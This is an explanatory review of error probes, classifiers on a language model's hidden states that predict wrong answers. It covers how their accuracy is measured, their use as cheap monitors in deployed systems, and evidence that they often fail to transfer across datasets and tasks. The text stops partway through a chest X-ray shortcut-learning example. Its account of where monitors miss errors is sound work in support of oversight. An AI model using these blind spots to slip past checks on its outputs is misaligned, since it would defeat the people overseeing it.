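# When Internal Error Probes Work Outside the Datasets They Were Trained On

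## What an error probe is and how its accuracy is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. An error probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal computations to estimate whether its answer is wrong. Researchers have studied these probes since about 2022, mostly in models answering factual, medical or mathematical questions. A probe often does well on new questions from the dataset it was trained on but is less accurate on other datasets, where it sometimes does no better than guessing. The size and cause of this drop determine whether people can rely on a probe to oversee a model.

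### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model whose internals anyone can inspect, this list has 2,560 entries. People can rarely interpret a single entry, but later layers use the whole list to choose the next token, so it may also contain information about whether the answer will be right.

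To build a probe, researchers start from questions with known answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let the model answer each question freely ("The capital of Connecticut is Hartford...") and then graded the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. Either a text-matching rule or a second language model can do the grading. The probe learns from these grades, so the choice of grader determines what counts as an error. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) graded 650 reading-comprehension answers by their word overlap with the reference. Its main rule marked 180 of them as errors, while a more lenient cut-off marked 133 and a rule that required an exact match marked 274.

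For each graded answer the researcher stores one vector, h, the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The probe is then a formula with adjustable weights:

p(error) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ converts the total, w·h + b, into an error probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Logistic regression fits the probe by finding the w and b that make the recorded grades most probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. The probe can then score a new answer from its hidden state, without the correct answer.

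A probe's accuracy has to be measured on answers that were not used to fit it, because a good fit to the training answers proves very little. Jafar and colleagues had about 322 training answers from each dataset and 2,560 weights to adjust. With more weights than examples, a linear formula can nearly always reproduce the grades perfectly, even if they were assigned at random.

Probes vary in complexity. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then scored each new question by where its hidden state fell along the line between the two averages. Once they had stored the hidden states, this took under three minutes on an ordinary processor. About 160 graded questions were enough for a robust result, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000.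 In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed their probes to be small neural networks, but many of the probes that performed best in tuning were linear. Researchers usually test several layers and keep the one that works best, which tends to be in the middle of the network or somewhat later.

### Where the probe takes its reading

Some probes, including those of Jafar and colleagues and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A high score can then trigger a document search or a human review before the model gives a wrong answer. But as Orgad and colleagues point out, the hidden state at that moment is the same whatever answer follows. If the model answers the same question correctly on some tries and wrongly on others, the probe gives every try the same score.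 That score is closer to an estimate of how difficult the question is for this model.

A reading taken after the answer can take the answer into account, but its accuracy depends on which token it is taken from. Orgad and colleagues tested Mistral-7b-instruct, an open model, on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, their probe scored 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the token that carries the answer ("Hartford"). Finding that token takes an extra step, for which they used another language model. Zhang and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps and often reach several provisional answers on the way. They took a reading at each one. The probe could partly predict whether an answer would be correct well before it appeared. A tenth of the way into a stretch of reasoning,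 accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79%.

In a third design, the model writes no answer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) put a medical question and a candidate answer into the prompt, asked whether the answer was correct, and read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The wrong answers were the false options from a multiple-choice exam. A probe trained on them learns to recognise mistakes that exam writers invent, which may differ from the mistakes the model would make in its own answers.

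The label needs as much care as the reading point, because probes can use the same hidden state to predict different things. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) studies models that judge whether a program is correct. It trains one probe to predict whether the program works and another to predict whether the model's verdict is right. Only the second is an error probe for the judging model. If the model correctly calls a broken program broken, the two probes should give opposite answers, because the program is faulty but the verdict is right.

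### Errors, false statements and lies

Error probes differ from truth probes, which classify statements that someone else wrote. In an early and much-cited example, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fed two open models 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and trained a small neural network on the resulting hidden states. On test sets that were half true and half false, it classified 71% to 83% of the sentences correctly, depending on the model. Despite the paper's title, the labels record whether a sentence is true, not whether a model lied, and most of the sentences were not written by a model. A probe for lying needs training data in which a model asserts something that conflicts with its own information. A model that lacks a fact and guesses wrongly has made an error without lying, so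 its answer would be labeled as honest for a lie probe and as an error for an error probe.

A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had studied models' own errors. Using models of up to 52 billion parameters, the Anthropic team trained a predictor of "P(IK)", the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. For each question, they drew 30 answers from the model and used the share that were correct as the target. The predictor was not quite a probe by today's definition, because they retrained the whole model along with the small component added to produce the estimate. When trained only on trivia questions, it generalized in part to arithmetic, code and story completion, though its probabilities there were often far off.

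Kadavath and colleagues also noted that the predictor might learn how hard a question is for models in general instead of whether this model can answer it, a doubt that applies to every probe since. To check, they compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of them got right. Each model's predictor gave higher estimates on the questions its own model got right than on those only the other got right, but the gap was only about six percentage points, which is weak evidence that the predictor uses information specific to its own model.

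### Why overseers want such a probe

Models used at scale produce far more output than people can check. A second language model can check it instead, but this takes much more computation than a probe. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) estimates that a monitoring model needs roughly 2PL arithmetic operations, where P is its number of parameters and L is the number of tokens it reads. A probe on the last token needs about 2H, where H is the length of the hidden state. A monitor with four billion parameters therefore needs four trillion operations to read 500 tokens, while a probe on Gemma-3-4B needs about 5,000.

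McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimated that more elaborate probes, which take in every token, use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors. These estimates hold only if the hidden states already exist because the monitored model has just produced the text. An overseer who has to run the text through a model again needs a full pass, which removes most of the advantage. An overseer without access to the model's internals cannot use a probe.

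Developers already use probes to monitor language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added them to live deployments of Gemini, the company's main model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists further designs, including one from OpenAI, and describes a common arrangement in which a probe that needs little compute screens every interaction and passes suspicious ones to a reviewer that needs more. These monitors mostly look for harmful behaviour. For factual errors, the probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) flag made-up names and other entities while the model is still writing, so that the system can stop and decline to answer.

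The other attraction of error probes is that they might catch errors that give no outward sign. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that confident wrong answers are more dangerous because an answer that expresses doubt at least prompts the reader to check. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds that a significant share of wrong answers comes with high certainty even when the model can produce the correct answer under other conditions, and *HACK* (2025) treats such cases as a separate type of failure. A monitor that relies on the model's stated confidence or output probabilities will tend to miss these errors, but a probe could catch them if the hidden states contain information that those signals lack.

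The evidence for that hope is mixed. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting false answers. The detectors reacted more strongly to answers in which the model expressed doubt than to confident errors. But internal signals were more informative than output signals for errors that no rephrasing of the question could correct. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by how the model behaved over 30 attempts and trained probes to recognise each pattern. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 on questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 on questions where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, which are the cases an overseer would most like to find.

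Probes on different models make correlated errors, just as the models' written verdicts do. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. This happened for 13.3% of false claims with written verdicts and 9.1% with truth probes on the two models' hidden states. The whole improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, because each probe made fewer mistakes and so fewer fell on the same claim. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.28 with probes and 0.25 with written verdicts.

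### AUROC, average precision, calibration and threshold

Suppose a probe scores five answers, and a grader then finds that two of them are wrong.

| Answer | Error score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | wrong |
| B | 0.75 | right |
| C | 0.60 | right |
| D | 0.40 | wrong |
| E | 0.10 | right |

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. The table contains six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Answer A outranks all three right answers and D outranks only E, so the wrong answer ranks higher in four of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.67. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 means that every wrong answer ranks above every right one. The value can fall below 0.5 when a pattern that went with errors in one dataset goes with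 correct answers in another. Orgad and colleagues count values below 0.5 as equally far above it in their comparisons between datasets, so 0.3 becomes 0.7. This is reasonable for testing whether a signal exists, but an overseer running the probe would get the 0.3.

AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking, but a reviewer with limited time cares about the top. Average precision gives the top more weight. At each wrong answer, it takes the share of answers up to and including that one that are wrong, then averages these shares. The share is one of one at A and two of four at D, so the average precision is 0.75. If the wrong answers were ranked second and third instead, AUROC would still be 0.67, but average precision would fall to 0.58.

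Average precision also depends on the error rate, the share of all answers that are wrong, because a random ranking scores about that share. In the medical datasets of Jafar and colleagues, the error rate ranged from 6.2% to 71.5%. An average precision of 0.4 would be excellent at an error rate of 6.2% but worse than chance at 71.5%. Plain accuracy is even less useful, because in a dataset with 8 errors among 130 answers, a rule that never flags anything is right 94% of the time.

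Neither measure tests whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of answers with a predicted error probability of 0.3 are wrong, and likewise for other probabilities. The five scores in the table average 0.55, but only 40% of the answers are wrong, so the probe overstates the risk for these answers, though five are too few to judge its calibration. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins, often ten, and averages the gap between the predicted and observed error frequencies.

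Zhang and colleagues found gaps of mostly 0.10 or less on new items from the training dataset. Mishra and colleagues found that the raw scores of their medical probes were badly miscalibrated. They tried two standard corrections: Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted logistic curve, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Both corrections must be fitted on graded answers and can be trusted only for similar answers.

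To act on a score, an overseer has to choose a threshold above which an answer counts as suspect. With a threshold of 0.5, the example probe flags A, B and C, so it catches one of the two errors and raises two false alarms. At 0.8 it flags only A, so it still catches one error but raises no false alarms. If every score were half as large on a new dataset, the ranking, AUROC and average precision would not change, but no score would reach 0.5, so the probe would flag nothing.

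Even without such a shift, a probe with a high AUROC can miss many of the cases it is meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, which detects high-stakes conversations rather than errors, averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test datasets, it found 43% of the high-stakes conversations when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. The best language-model monitor found 55%.

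### Random splits, held-out datasets and held-out task families

All these numbers depend on which answers the tester holds out. The easiest method is a random split, which means shuffling one dataset, training the probe on most of it, and testing it on the rest. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used 80% of their data for fitting and 20% for validation. The score on the held-out items is the in-dataset score. Careful studies also keep related items on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising material from training. Mishra and colleagues did this with the correct and incorrect versions of each medical fact, and Jafar and colleagues did it with questions about the same passage.

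A held-out dataset comes from a different source than the training data and is not used in training. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. They chose the layer using only TriviaQA and kept it for every test, because picking the best layer for each test set uses the grades that the probe is supposed to predict. Mishra and colleagues did pick layers for each test set when they tested different writing styles, which somewhat inflates the probe's measured accuracy, but they fixed the layer in advance for their tests on other datasets.

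Datasets with different names can also overlap. Jafar and colleagues found 29 pairs of nearly identical questions across two of their nine medical datasets, both of which draw on the same exam. The early test by Azaria and Mitchell falls between a random split and a held-out dataset. They tested on a topic absent from training, but they had made the false sentences for five of the six topics in the same way, by replacing a value with one from another row of a table.

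The most demanding test holds out a whole task family, a group of datasets that call for the same kind of work. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on trivia and tested it on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Jafar and colleagues trained probes on medical questions answered from memory and tested them on questions about a supplied passage, and also did the reverse.

A random split cannot replace either of the harder tests, because the training and test items share everything the dataset's makers held fixed, including the mix of topics, question style, grading rule and error rate. Suppose a dataset contains questions about capital cities, which a model answers well, and questions about birth years, which it answers badly. A probe that only detects whether a question asks for a year will get a high in-dataset score, because the test items follow the same pattern. On a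 dataset of only birth-year questions, it will score 0.5. A probe that detects a real sign of error could get the same in-dataset score as this one, and adding more test items from the same source would not distinguish the two.

Bhandari and colleagues give three possible explanations for a drop in a probe's accuracy on new data. The probe may have learned incidental features, such as answer length, that correlated with errors in the training data. Its formula may be too simple to capture the signal. Or the model may contain no signal of its own correctness that holds across domains, in which case no choice of training data or formula would make the probe transfer.

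## How much accuracy probes lose on new datasets and new tasks

How much accuracy a probe loses depends on what changes between its training data and the new data. The new questions may be reworded versions of the old ones, come from a different exam, or involve a different kind of task. Most published tests change the style, the topics, the source of the wrong answers and the difficulty at once. Mishra and colleagues argue that changing them together explains why researchers still disagree about whether probes transfer, and they built a test that changes one thing at a time.

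### The same material in a new form

The study took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical-note shorthand, and internet slang. The study trained linear probes for four open models, with two to eight billion parameters, on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles. Each style covered the same test questions, so a gap between styles could not come from a difference in medical content. The probes classified answers supplied to the models rather than answers the models generated.

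The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.775 on textbook prose and lost an average of 0.095 on the other styles. Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models. The loss depends somewhat on the rule for picking the layer, and ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across three rules. It depends less on the source of the rewritten texts, and was 0.079 with texts from Gemini 3 Flash.

Because chance is 0.5, losses are easier to compare as shares of a probe's lead over chance. Here the lead fell from 0.275 to 0.18, about two-thirds of its original size. That is a good result for texts this different. The clinical notes and the slang had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions, where perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model.

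Results varied more between models when Mishra and colleagues applied the same probes to 84 unedited patient questions from a public medical forum, using doctors' replies to establish the correct answers. The AUROC was 0.695 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Meta's Llama-3-8B, about the same as on the rewritten texts. For the two smaller models, both from the Gemma series, it was only 0.606 and 0.542. Forum questions differ from exam questions in more than style, so style may not explain all of that loss.

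Changing the medical specialty reduced the probes' AUROC the least. Another dataset supplied specialty labels for 351 of the questions, covering 15 specialties. When probes were trained on seven specialties and tested on the other eight, over five random splits, AUROC fell by only 0.031. Average AUROC varied much more between specialties than this drop, from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology. The probes did no worse on rare diseases than on common ones in any combination of model and style, perhaps because the distinctive vocabulary of rare diseases makes right and wrong answers easier to separate.

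A robot study suggests that probes can lose much more accuracy than this when the appearance of the images changes. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict, at each step of a simulated task, whether the robot was about to fail. They trained it on runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, which cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. In failed runs with the same rectangle, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. When the researchers instead shifted the image, as if the camera had been knocked, the same probe's AUROC was 0.689 and its average precision fell from 0.35 to 0.06.

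Only the disturbance was new; the tasks and starting positions stayed the same. But the test runs with the rectangle also used the same random seed as the training runs, so the probe may have been tested on near-copies of its training data. The shifted images would have sent the robot along different paths, making near-copies less likely. Part of the drop from 0.972 to 0.689 is therefore probably due to an inflated first score, and the size of the true loss is unknown. The score of 0.689 does show that the probe responded to something besides the rectangle, though that could still be image damage in general or how far the task had advanced.

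### A different exam

Mishra and colleagues then tested their MedQA probes, without retraining, on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams. The average AUROC fell by 0.21, which erased about three-quarters of the probes' advantage over chance and left the four models between 0.52 and 0.60. On 500 medical questions from MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, the average fell by 0.12. All three datasets have four options per question, with the incorrect options written by experts.

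The form of the questions does not seem to explain the loss, although many MedQA questions describe a patient's case at length. Sonnet rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as case descriptions like MedQA's, without changing the wording of the right or wrong answers. If the form had caused the loss, this should have undone some of it, but the AUROC was 0.559 on the rewritten questions and 0.561 on the originals.

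Style and topic cannot account for the loss on MedMCQA either. Their effects add up to between 0.095 and 0.149, depending on the model, which is less than the loss. Mishra and colleagues conclude by elimination that the cause is how the items are built, most likely how the exam's writers devise wrong options and how tempting they make them. They did not measure how tempting the options are, and other differences, such as harder questions or more mistakes in the answer key, could also contribute.

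A probe's score may drop on a new dataset because the probe does not transfer, or because right and wrong answers there are hard for any probe to tell apart. Comparing it with a probe trained on the new dataset helps separate these causes. In the reverse test by Mishra and colleagues, a probe trained on MedMCQA scored 0.607 on MedQA, where probes trained on MedQA average 0.775. At least that loss of about 0.17 therefore comes from the change of training data.

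Jafar and colleagues trained probes to predict errors in Gemma-3-4B's own answers, one on each of nine medical collections ranging from official health pages and exam questions to patient forums. They tested each probe on the other eight collections, which gave 72 pairs. The average AUROC was 0.624 on new questions from the training collection and 0.558 on the other eight. Differences in difficulty cancel out in this comparison because every collection serves equally often as training and test data. A probe trained on the test collection beat the transferred one in 49 of the 72 pairs.

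These probes initially scored only 0.124 above chance, so the loss of 0.066 erased roughly half of their lead, even though it was smaller than the 0.21 loss on MedMCQA. The resulting score of 0.558 is of little use to a reviewer.

The results for single pairs are less reliable than the average. AUROC ranged from 0.378, for a probe moved from exam questions to HealthCareMagic, a set of online consultations, to 0.808, for one moved from official health pages to African clinical questions. Each test set held about 130 answers, and in three of the nine only 8 to 10 were wrong. With 8 errors and 122 correct answers, a probe with no signal would score between about 0.29 and 0.71 in 95% of tests. On the test set from the consultation site iCliniq, which had eight errors, the site's own probe scored 0.479 and a probe trained on the other eight collections scored 0.833. Even with 19 errors, the HealthCareMagic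 score of 0.378 is within the range that chance produces.

Probes transferred better between reading comprehension datasets than between medical ones. Jafar and colleagues ran the same experiment on five datasets in which Gemma finds the answer in a supplied passage. Across 20 pairs of training and test datasets, the average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.709, so the probes kept about four-fifths of their advantage over chance (0.5). Individual pairs ranged from 0.526 to 0.834. These five datasets had more in common than the medical ones, because Jafar and colleagues used the same template for every passage and question and graded every answer with the same word-overlap rule.

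### Factual questions from other sources

The most encouraging results come from short factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on five other question sets. For comparison, they trained a second predictor on only the wording of the TriviaQA questions, as represented by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the AUROC of each, averaged over the six models.

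| Test questions | Probe | Wording only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions from the training dataset) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Winners of Olympic events | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K mathematical word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 |

On trivia questions, a predictor that used only the wording predicted errors slightly better than the probe, which used the model's hidden states. On questions about cities, sums and birth years, the wording-based predictor did much worse than the probe. This is good evidence that the probe had learned something beyond the phrasing of trivia questions.

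The probe also scored higher on cities and sums than on trivia, but this does not show that it was better suited to those questions. AUROC can rise on a new dataset simply because the dataset mixes very easy items with very hard ones, which are easier to rank than items of middling difficulty. The Olympic questions were harder to rank, and the probe's AUROC on them ranged from 0.59 to 0.77. It was highest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the largest model in the study.

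Over all six models, trivia was the best training data for probes that had to work on other datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that its variety leaves fewer dataset-specific patterns for a probe to pick up. When they trained probes on narrower sets, such as cities or birth years, the probes sometimes worked on other questions but often did not. Probes on the large Llama transferred well across more pairs of datasets than probes on any other model.

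In smaller models, transfer from trivia was weaker. Bhandari and colleagues tested three models with two to three billion parameters, using small neural networks as probes. With ordinary right-or-wrong labels, the average AUROC was 0.71 on TriviaQA, 0.65 on HaluEval, a benchmark for made-up answers, and 0.59 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. A different labelling scheme raised the transferred scores to 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA. The PopQA figures are harder to interpret because the models often asked which person or thing the question was about, and the automatic grader counted these requests as wrong.

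*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports on probes trained in eight models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On HaluEval, these probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which means they tended to rate wrong answers as more likely to be correct than right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. On three other question sets, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66, while probes trained on those sets scored considerably higher.

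The two experiments used HaluEval in very different ways. Bhandari and colleagues discarded its passages and had each model write its own answers. The probes trained on TruthfulQA were tested on HaluEval's ready-made combinations of question, passage and answer, which look nothing like the short pairs of misconception and correction in their training data. To judge how far a test dataset is from the training data, one has to know who wrote the answers and what else was in the prompt, not just the dataset's name.

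The loss also depends on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes for Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, PopQA and a new dataset called ConfabQA. The study measured each probe's margin, which is how many percentage points more accurate it is than always guessing the more common grade. Llama's probes had an average margin of 18.9 points on the dataset they were trained on and 15.2 points on the other two, so they kept about 81% of it. On datasets they weren't trained on, Gemma's probes were on average less accurate than always guessing the more common grade, by about half their original margin. Qwen's average margin also became slightly negative, but it was small even on the training dataset.

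This kind of margin is a stricter test than AUROC because it also requires the old threshold to suit the new dataset. Gemma's negative margin therefore doesn't prove that the ranking failed. Bhandari and colleagues measured AUROC on the same Gemma and Llama models. With ordinary labels, probes trained on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA scored 0.54 for Gemma and 0.64 for Llama, so Llama's advantage holds for ranking as well.

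Part of that advantage may come from detecting refusals. Kazei graded answers such as "I don't know" as not correct, and Llama declined to answer 63% of the PopQA questions while Qwen declined under 2%, so a probe could do well on Llama simply by predicting refusals. When Kazei removed the refusals, Llama's probes kept about 83% of their lead over predictors that used only the question, but this check used new questions from the same dataset and did not test transfer. Model size does not explain the gap, because a Qwen model with four billion parameters did hardly better than the smaller one. Kazei favors the explanation that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it tends to get confidently wrong, a step that the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma do not mention. No one has yet tested this by training the same model with and without that step.

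### A different kind of task

The trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues failed on GSM8K, a set of word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 in all six models, and training on more trivia questions made no difference. Probes trained on GSM8K itself reached decent scores there, so the hidden states contained usable information about these errors that the trivia probes did not pick up.

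The GSM8K-trained probes show that hidden states read before the answer can reveal whether a multi-step solution will succeed. The other probes read the same hidden states at the same moment, so the timing of the reading does not explain their poorer results.

Jafar and colleagues found that probes trained on one of their two task families did no better than chance on the other. A probe trained on all nine medical collections had an average AUROC of 0.500 on the five reading datasets (95% interval 0.44 to 0.56). Training on reading and testing on medical questions gave 0.489 (0.44 to 0.54). The fair comparison is with probes that were also trained on several datasets but tested on an unseen one from the same family, which averaged 0.627 on medical questions and 0.763 on reading.

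An average score at chance can hide individual scores well above and below it. On SearchQA, a reading dataset in which 72 of the 130 test answers were wrong, the medical probe scored 0.357. Chance alone would not usually produce a score that far below 0.5, so the probe was probably ranking errors backwards. The best score in the study's cross-family tests, 0.739, is weak evidence because it came from iCliniq, which had only eight errors.

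It is unclear from this result which difference between the families caused the failure. Only the reading questions came with a passage, and the topics differed. The grading also differed, with a second language model judging the medical answers and word overlap used to grade the reading ones. A probe that perfectly predicts one grader's verdicts might still score poorly against another's.

According to Jafar and colleagues, Evan Duan's *Do Correctness Probes Transfer?* (2026) tested every combination of seven datasets in three model families and found that probes transferred better within task families than between them. Orgad and colleagues had earlier reported that probes transfer only between tasks that require similar skills.

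The largest set of such pairs is in Mehrafarin and Konstas's *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve 25 reasoning tasks step by step, and stored the models' hidden states. They then reran each question with an instruction to give only the answer, and replaced the last hidden state of the prompt with one of the stored ones. They labeled the stored state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained the probes to predict this label from the stored state alone.

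This label records whether a hidden state carries enough information to produce the right answer in a second run, which is related to error but not the same thing. A chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still contain states that do, so a probe that scores perfectly on this label may miss the error an overseer cares about.

| Where the probe was tested | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
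| New questions from its own task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task of the same reasoning type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| A task of a different reasoning type | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Most of the loss appeared when probes were tested on a new task of the same reasoning type. Switching to a different type lowered scores by only another 0.05 or 0.06. Training on another task of the same type, such as logical or temporal reasoning, therefore helps a little but is a poor substitute for training on the task itself. Arithmetic differed from the other types, as it had for the trivia probes. In Llama, transfer between arithmetic and the other types averaged 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 among the other types.

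Unlike the medical and reading probes, these did not fall to chance. In both models, a probe scored above 0.5 in 587 of the 600 pairs of different tasks. The tasks must therefore share some signal, though it may not represent correctness itself. Every chain of reasoning moves towards an answer, and a state after the model has worked out the answer presumably recovers it more often than an early state does. A probe that only tracked progress through the chain could therefore score above chance on nearly every task.

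Probes can also transfer in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict the verdict a model will give when it checks an answer. A probe trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA probe scored only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for a probe trained on MNLI. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes transferred from long texts to short answers but not from short answers to long texts. Testing in only one direction can therefore make transfer look much better or much worse than it would in reverse.

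### What the successful transfers have in common

Two of the successes are well supported. The trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues worked on cities, birth years and simple sums in all six models, with thousands of questions in each set, and clearly outperformed a predictor based on wording. The reading-comprehension probes of Jafar and colleagues kept most of their lead across 20 pairs of datasets, while predictors based on the prompt's words or length stayed near chance. The finding that probes withstand changes of style and specialty is also well supported, although these changes are smaller and the models did not write the answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, two independent studies found that probes trained on trivia transfer partly to other factual questions.

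A high score on the training dataset did not guarantee a high score on new ones. The MedQA probes started at 0.775 and lost three-quarters of their lead on a new exam, while the reading probes started at 0.759 and lost a fifth of theirs on new reading datasets. Surface similarity to the training data was no better a guide. The patient forum was further from MedQA than either of the other exams by every surface measure that Mishra and colleagues tried, but the probes on the two larger models scored better on the forum than on MedMCQA.

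In the successful cases, wrong answers seem to arise in the same way in the training data and the new data. Rewriting a medical question in slang keeps the same exam writer's wrong option, and the probe still works fairly well. It mostly fails on MedMCQA, where other people wrote the wrong options. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are popular misconceptions, did worse than chance on HaluEval's prepared answers. When a model answers questions itself, its errors about cities, birth years and trivia all tend to come from missing facts, whereas in a word problem it can have every fact it needs and still get a step wrong.

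This pattern comes from a handful of studies, and some results don't fit it well. The trivia probes ranked answers to simple sums well, even though simple sums have little to do with missing facts. Transfer was poor between the nine medical collections of Jafar and colleagues, even though all nine contain a single model's own answers, graded in the same way. But those probes were weak even on the collections they were trained on, so they are a poor test of the pattern.

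Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues sorted the birth-year questions by the trivia probe's score for one model. The correct answers that the probe rated safest, meaning least likely to be wrong, were about very famous people, such as Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Wrong answers that it rated as safe were often off by only a year or a few years. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" were at the opposite end of the scale. A probe that registers how familiar the model is with a subject would produce this ordering. Such a probe would work on any questions where unfamiliarity is the main cause of error, but it would miss mistakes about familiar subjects.

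## How a probe can learn the dataset instead of the error

A probe can fail on new data because it learned to recognise where its training examples came from. Medical researchers documented this kind of failure in 2018, several years before work on error probes began.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues described CheXNet, a neural network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. They reported its accuracy on images from a single source, the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) to test whether it would work in other hospitals.

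The study used 158,323 X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labeling rules also differed, and at Mount Sinai an image counted as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

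The team trained one network on each of the two large collections and a third on both together. For comparison, they ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone. That ranking gives everyone in the same hospital the same score, so its AUROC within any one hospital is 0.5.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai and NIH together | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
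| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Hospital's pneumonia rate only | 0.861 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the joint test set, the pooled network scored 0.931, much higher than the other two networks. But when tested on Mount Sinai or NIH separately, it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone, and in Indiana it scored only 0.815.

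The 0.931 is misleading because much of it came from telling the two hospitals apart. The drop in Indiana doesn't mean that pooling damaged the network, which scored higher there than either single-hospital network. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, though, and the 95% interval for the pooled network's score runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues varied only the gap in prevalence. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each large hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, and it was equally common in men and women.

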